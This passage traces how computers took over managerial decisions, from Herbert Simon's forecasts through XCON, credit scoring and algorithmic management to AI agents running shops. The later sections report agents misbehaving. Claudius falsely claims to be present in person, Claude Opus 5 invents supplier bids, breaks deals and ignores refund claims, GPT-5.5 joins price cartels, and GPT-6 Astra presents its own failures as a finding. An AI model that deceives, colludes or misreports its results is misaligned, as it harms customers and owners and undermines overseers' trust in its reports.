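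He also acknowledged that existing programs lacked the large memory his design required. With John Hayes, he had built a program that turned written instructions for simple puzzles into input for a problem solver, but nobody had built anything similar for a company's affairs. So the paper made a plausible case that heuristic programming could eventually handle ill-structured problems, 13 years after Simon had predicted that machines would duplicate human problem-solving within a decade. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) re-examined the theory in light of four decades of later research and supported Simon's claim that the same principles apply to all problems, though differently as problems become more ill structured.

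Simon revised *The New Science of Management Decision* in 1977. He added a fourth phase, review, in which managers assess their past choices, to the original three of intelligence, design and choice. After corresponding with Simon about intuition, Mintzberg (1977) began to question Simon's view of it in *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"*. Simon held that intuition is recognition, in which an experienced manager sees a familiar pattern and remembers what to do, much as a chess master does. Mintzberg came to think that intuition was a separate process, which analysis could not replace.

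If Simon was right, a programmer could in principle copy an executive's intuition by storing enough patterns. The practical difficulty was the number of patterns required. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a chess master knows tens of thousands, even though chess has only six kinds of piece.

### Decision support systems

Other researchers used Simon's categories to argue for leaving decisions to managers. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, replaced "programmed" and "nonprogrammed" with "structured" and "unstructured", and applied the terms to each phase of a decision (intelligence, design and choice). A decision is structured if people know definite procedures for all three phases, semi-structured if they know them for one or two, and unstructured if they know them for none.

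Gorry and Scott Morton combined a scale of how structured decisions are with three levels of management activity, from day-to-day operations to strategic planning. Their table showed that most firms had spent their computing budgets on structured decisions. For less structured ones, they proposed decision support systems, software that gives managers data and models but leaves the decision to them. Scott Morton had already tested such a system with marketing and production managers who planned the output of laundry equipment. The managers proposed plans and chose one, and the computer could display sales and inventory figures and project a plan's effects.

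This division of labour was close to the partnership Licklider had foreseen in 1960. The General Problem Solver's main weakness also mattered less, because the manager formulated the problem.

Little similarly proposed to remedy unused models with a "decision calculus", a set of procedures for combining data with a manager's own judgments. It had to be simple, hard to get absurd answers from, easy to control, adaptable, complete on important issues and easy to communicate with. If no data existed on how sales would respond to more advertising, for instance, the manager could enter an estimate.

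The evidence on whether this improved decisions was mixed. Little cites two field experiments and a laboratory study in which people decided better with models that included such estimates. But in two sets of laboratory experiments by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin, people who used a model calibrated with their own judgments made worse decisions on average.

Decision support systems spread from the late 1970s, as supermarket scanning and other automated transactions produced far more data. By the mid-1980s, the data and computing power available for marketing packaged goods had grown about a thousandfold. Even then, analysts usually operated the computers to answer managers' questions.

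### Expert systems

R1, the most successful attempt to automate expert judgment in this period, relied on very little search. It was an expert system, a program that applies many hand-written rules taken from specialists to a narrow task. John McDermott developed it at Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold VAX-11 computers in many combinations of parts.

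A typical VAX-11 had about 90 components. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that R1 took a customer's purchase order, worked out which parts to add or substitute to make it complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. A simplified rule might add a controller if the order included a disk drive but no controller to run it. At almost every step, some rule matched the state of the order and determined what to do next, so R1 rarely had to try an option and then undo it. R1 resembled the recognition half of Simon's 1973 design, with a memory limited to one company's products.

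Digital's manufacturing organisation used R1 regularly from January 1980. It called the system XCON (Polit 1984, *R1 and Beyond*). Estimates from the second half of the 1980s put the company's savings at $25 million to $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant attention because each new product brought new parts and restrictions. XCON began with fewer than 1,000 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987, when Digital's staff were changing roughly half of them every year.

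XCON configured orders, which technicians had done before, rather than making the managerial decisions Simon had forecast. The same task came up thousands of times, and anyone could check a configuration by seeing whether the computer worked. XCON's developers still found a procedure for work that had depended on experience. Managers continued to decide which computers to develop, what to charge and whether to accept an unusual order.

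Other companies soon wanted expert systems, and their enthusiasm worried some researchers. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations had risen too high.

In 1980, the year by which Simon had expected machines to be capable of any work a man can do, XCON was just entering service. Computers handled payrolls, order processing and much inventory control, but no program could do the whole job of a manager at any level. This was still true in 1985, Simon's outer limit for replacing people in every function of an organisation. Managers did have better tools by then. Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, reported that firms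 had sold more than two million personal computers. By a rough estimate, about 70% went to professionals, many of them managers. They wrote that almost 25 years of research had produced little evidence that Leavitt and Whisler were right about how computers would change companies.

Cuts to middle management came soon afterwards. By one estimate, American organisations shed more than a million managers and staff professionals between 1979 and 1988. One large oil company cut its management by 40% in a restructuring, and within weeks the president asked for a better control system for the new senior team. The resulting software did the work of scores of analysts and middle managers who had prepared charts, passed on information and coordinated operations. The remaining line managers had more responsibility than before.

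## Machines and managerial decisions from the 1990s to 2026

From the late 1980s, large firms automated many decisions that employees had made by judgment. Most were small and came up thousands of times a day, and few of the programs used to make them resembled the General Problem Solver.

| Decision | Who used to make it | What replaced the person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve a consumer loan | Loan officer | A statistical score fitted to past loans |
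| How many seats on a flight to hold back for late, full-fare passengers | Reservations staff | Demand forecasts combined with operations research |
| Which shop assistants work which hours | Store manager | A forecast of customer numbers and a scheduling program |
| How much to bid for an online advertisement | Media buyer | A predicted chance of a click and an automated auction |

Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow estimated in *Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992) that using computers to control seats and overbooking had earned the airline $1.4 billion over three years. The method was operations research, which Simon had expected to handle programmed decisions. Consumer lending is a more interesting case for his forecast because loan officers had relied on judgment and experience, which Simon's 1960 book associated with nonprogrammed decisions.

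### The loan officer and the scorecard

A loan officer traditionally interviewed the applicant, checked references and formed a view of the person's character and income. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to replace this judgment with calculated scores. Lenders were slow to adopt scoring. The company's general-purpose FICO score appeared only in 1989, and scoring spread through American mortgage lending in the mid-1990s.

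To build a scorecard, an analyst collects thousands of old loans and records what the lender knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid. A common method, logistic regression, assumes that

ln(odds of repayment) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the borrower and each w is a weight. The computer finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The analyst then rescales them into points.

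In an invented scorecard, a score of 600 means 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and every additional 20 points doubles those odds. Everyone starts with 540 points. Two years without a missed payment adds 50, low card balances add 30, and opening a new account in the past six months subtracts 20. An applicant with all three features scores 600. An otherwise identical applicant who missed a payment in the past two years scores 550, with odds of about 5.3 to 1.

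If a repaid loan earns the lender $400 and a default costs $6,000, the lender breaks even when the odds of repayment are 15 to 1, which is a score of 580. It expects to make about $194 on the first applicant and lose about $615 on the second, so it approves the first and refuses the second without anyone having to meet them.

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, measured the effects of automated scoring at a large car-finance company. Profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and the rest from offering larger loans to safer ones. Profitability also became more similar across dealerships, which suggests that the score replaced local knowledge that had been better in some places than in others. The study covers only one company, but it is much better evidence than Clarkson had for his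 trust investment program, because it measures money earned rather than agreement with an expert.

People still handled the exceptions. In 1995 Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, introduced an automated underwriting system that accepted straightforward applications and referred doubtful ones to a human underwriter. Loan officers continued to assess large business loans, which have few comparable cases. Managers also chose the cutoff for approval and decided which kinds of loan to offer.

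People also had to notice when a changing market made a model's weights wrong. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, found that default models fitted to older American mortgages underpredicted defaults once lenders were selling most of their loans to investors. Lenders who did not expect to keep a loan had less reason to collect information that the model left out.

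### Fitted weights and hand-written rules

Credit scoring turned lending decisions that had depended on judgment into programmed ones, as Simon expected, but not through heuristic programming, which starts with the expert. Clarkson's program copied a trust officer's rules, so it could at best match the officer. A scorecard is built from the outcomes of past loans, so it can outperform the loan officer and use patterns that no loan officer ever noticed. But it needs thousands of similar cases with known results, which a company considering its first factory abroad does not have.

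Simon was comfortable with statistical prediction. In *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart 1994), an interview for the magazine *Omni*, he pointed out that his university predicted students' performance from school grades and test scores, and that these predictions always beat judgments made after interviewing applicants. He did not treat this method as a rival to heuristic programming, although it required no theory of how an admissions officer thinks.

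Large language models take learning from data much further. Training adjusts a model's billions of weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further on feedback about its answers and on whether it completes tasks. The resulting program accepts a problem in ordinary words, without the tables that the General Problem Solver needed.

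This also avoids much of Dreyfus's objection about background knowledge, because no one has to write that knowledge down. The drawback is that no one can read the knowledge stored in a language model's weights. An auditor can see why the applicant above lost 50 points, but cannot inspect the weights in the same way to find why the model recommended a supplier.

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It can still search, by trying an action, checking the result and trying something else. This is recognisably the selective search Simon described, except that most of the rules of thumb come from training.

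### What happened to managers

Managers did not disappear. In the US government's household survey, 10.7% of employed people were classed as "managers, officials and proprietors" (excluding farmers) in 1960, and about 12% were in management occupations in 2023. The definitions differ a good deal, since the 1960 group included many shopkeepers whom statisticians now class as sales supervisors, and today's group includes farmers. The government's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, gives a much lower figure of about 7% for 2023. These figures are too rough to show a change of a percentage point or two, but they would show a mass replacement of managers.

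Hierarchies did become flatter. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied job descriptions and reporting lines at more than 300 large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter. Computers taking over the work of passing information up and down could explain this, but so could other factors, such as tougher competition, and the study did not isolate computers as the cause. Wulf later found that chief executives of flattened firms became more involved in decisions lower down, which is closer to the centralisation Leavitt and Whisler predicted in 1958 than to the delegation that flat firms usually claim to practise.

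The best recent figures on what software does inside firms come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work that a supervisor once managed. The report's employer survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to sanctioning poor performance.

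| Managers whose firms use at least one tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| To instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| To monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| To evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

The high totals are partly due to the definition, which the OECD acknowledges is broad. It includes programs that only record working hours, and the tools need not use AI. But more than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, so programs that record hours cannot explain the whole result. Firms were more cautious about decisions with serious consequences. Across all six countries, 23% used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to penalize poor performance.

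Sixty percent of the managers who used the tools thought their own decisions had improved, and many said they had gained autonomy. Nearly two-thirds also had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Because the managers were judging their own decisions, their answers are weak evidence that those decisions improved. The answers are stronger evidence that software had taken over parts of supervision in most of these firms without replacing the supervisor.

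Corporate announcements are harder to interpret. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the company's divisions to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months. In October 2025 Amazon announced some 14,000 corporate job cuts, partly to remove management layers, and in the same message described AI as transformative. Jassy said days later that AI was not really behind the cuts, at least not yet. Neither the 15% target nor the number of job cuts measures how many managerial decisions had passed from managers to AI.

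### Simon and Langlois look back

In the *Omni* interview, Stewart asked Simon about AI researchers' rosy predictions. Simon replied that three of his four predictions from 1957 had come true within ten years. He said he was "off by a factor of four" on chess, since he now expected a computer to take 40 years to become champion instead of ten. His excuse was that he had expected far more people to work on computer chess because the field was so exciting.

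The new date was exactly right. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. But it did so by examining enormous numbers of positions, whereas Simon said that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100. The victory is therefore better evidence for his forecast of what computers would do than for his theory of how they would do it.

His defence of the other three predictions relies on weaker versions than the originals. In 1957 he and Newell predicted that a computer would write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. In 1994 he recalled this as music of "aesthetic interest", and his evidence was that several professional musicians had found some recordings interesting when he played them without saying what they were. The pieces came from the University of Illinois, whose composing computer he had already cited in the 1957 talk. He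 also recalled predicting that a computer would prove a significant theorem, whereas the 1957 prediction was that it would discover and prove an "important new" one.

In the interview, Simon said he would be willing to leave any decision to a computer, provided he knew how it was programmed. He had once hoped for a human pilot when landing at La Guardia in bad weather, but now hoped for a computer. The interview did not cover his forecast about management.

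In 2002, Langlois thought the corporation essay's forecasts about how people and machines would divide work had held up "remarkably well". Machines had taken over routine and well-defined work, and people had moved into maintenance, design, personal services and the kind of management that deals with surprises. Langlois described these people as buffers between an unpredictable world and a production system that needs predictable inputs. A physician, for example, turns a patient's complaints into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on.

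The observation is fair, but it supports Simon's reasoning less than Langlois suggests. Simon expected people to keep flexible work even when machines could do it, whereas in 2002 machines could not do most of it. Both situations produce the same division of labour, so one cannot tell from the jobs people held whether they kept flexible work because of comparative advantage or because machines were incapable of it.

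Langlois also forecast that machines would remain "idiots-savants", very good at a narrow set of tasks. He argued that this was not just because AI was difficult, but also because it is usually cheaper to simplify a task than to build a machine flexible enough for the original one. His example was Dell, which let customers choose their computer's processor, memory and drives from a menu. An automated system could handle the many combinations because every option was known in advance, but a request for something off the menu needed a person.

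General-purpose language models are strong evidence against the forecast. OpenAI describes a single model, GPT-6 Astra, that fills in forms, updates customer records, does online research, analyses scientific data and builds websites. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" matched most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick's standard leaves out dealing with other people, which took up most of the working day for the chief executives Mintzberg studied.

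Langlois had assumed that each new kind of flexibility would cost extra. Training a general model is very expensive, but the developer spreads that cost over every use, and a firm can give the model a new task by writing a page of instructions. The other half of the argument holds up better, since a bank with ten million card applications still has good reason to use a scorecard, which costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer each time.

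### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to find suppliers, choose and maintain the stock, set prices, deal with people who wanted a discount and avoid bankruptcy. People did the physical work.

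Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, but it ran the shop badly. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claudius also claimed to be standing at the vending machine in person and described its outfit.

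For the second phase, Anthropic supplied newer models and better tools, including reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, which set targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, as The Decoder reports, and the business became largely profitable. But Cash had much the same weakness as Claudius. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused, and refunds tripled.

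Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure. Before quoting a price, it had to look up the cost and delivery time. In Simon's terms, this turned a nonprogrammed decision into a programmed one, as firms have long done with inexperienced staff.

Customers who tried to trick the agents could still undo all this. In a trial at The Wall Street Journal's offices, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which ruined the business, according to Futurism.

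An office shop is a single case and its customers change, so Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that gives every model the same test. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and coping with failed deliveries and demands for refunds. Each run starts with $500, and the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

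A competitive version puts several agents on the same street and lets them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

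An owner would not want a manager who did this, however good the accounts looked. It also wasn't necessary for winning. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer, quoted suppliers' prices truthfully and still made more money than Claude Opus 4.7, which did neither. GPT-5.5 did, however, join price cartels. The simulation scores only the final balance, so it measures one part of management well and ignores the rest. Its task is also better structured than most executive work, because the agent never has to decide what kind of business to be in.

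Andon Labs has since moved from vending machines to AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. These businesses pay rent and employ staff, but their opening is better evidence of the company's confidence than of the agents' skill.

### Work without a score

Most professional work can't be judged by a bank balance. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of this kind from its own operations, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

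In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They caution that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Every output would have needed revision or a fresh start if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. Its mistake was in understanding the situation rather than in calculation. Simon called that part of a decision "intelligence", and the General Problem Solver left it to its users.

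Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference would be a serious handicap in a manager, who spends much of the day judging other people's work.

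These are a research group's tasks, so the results are weak evidence about decisions such as settling a grievance or closing a plant, and a strict pass mark doesn't count partial progress. Models can already do some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
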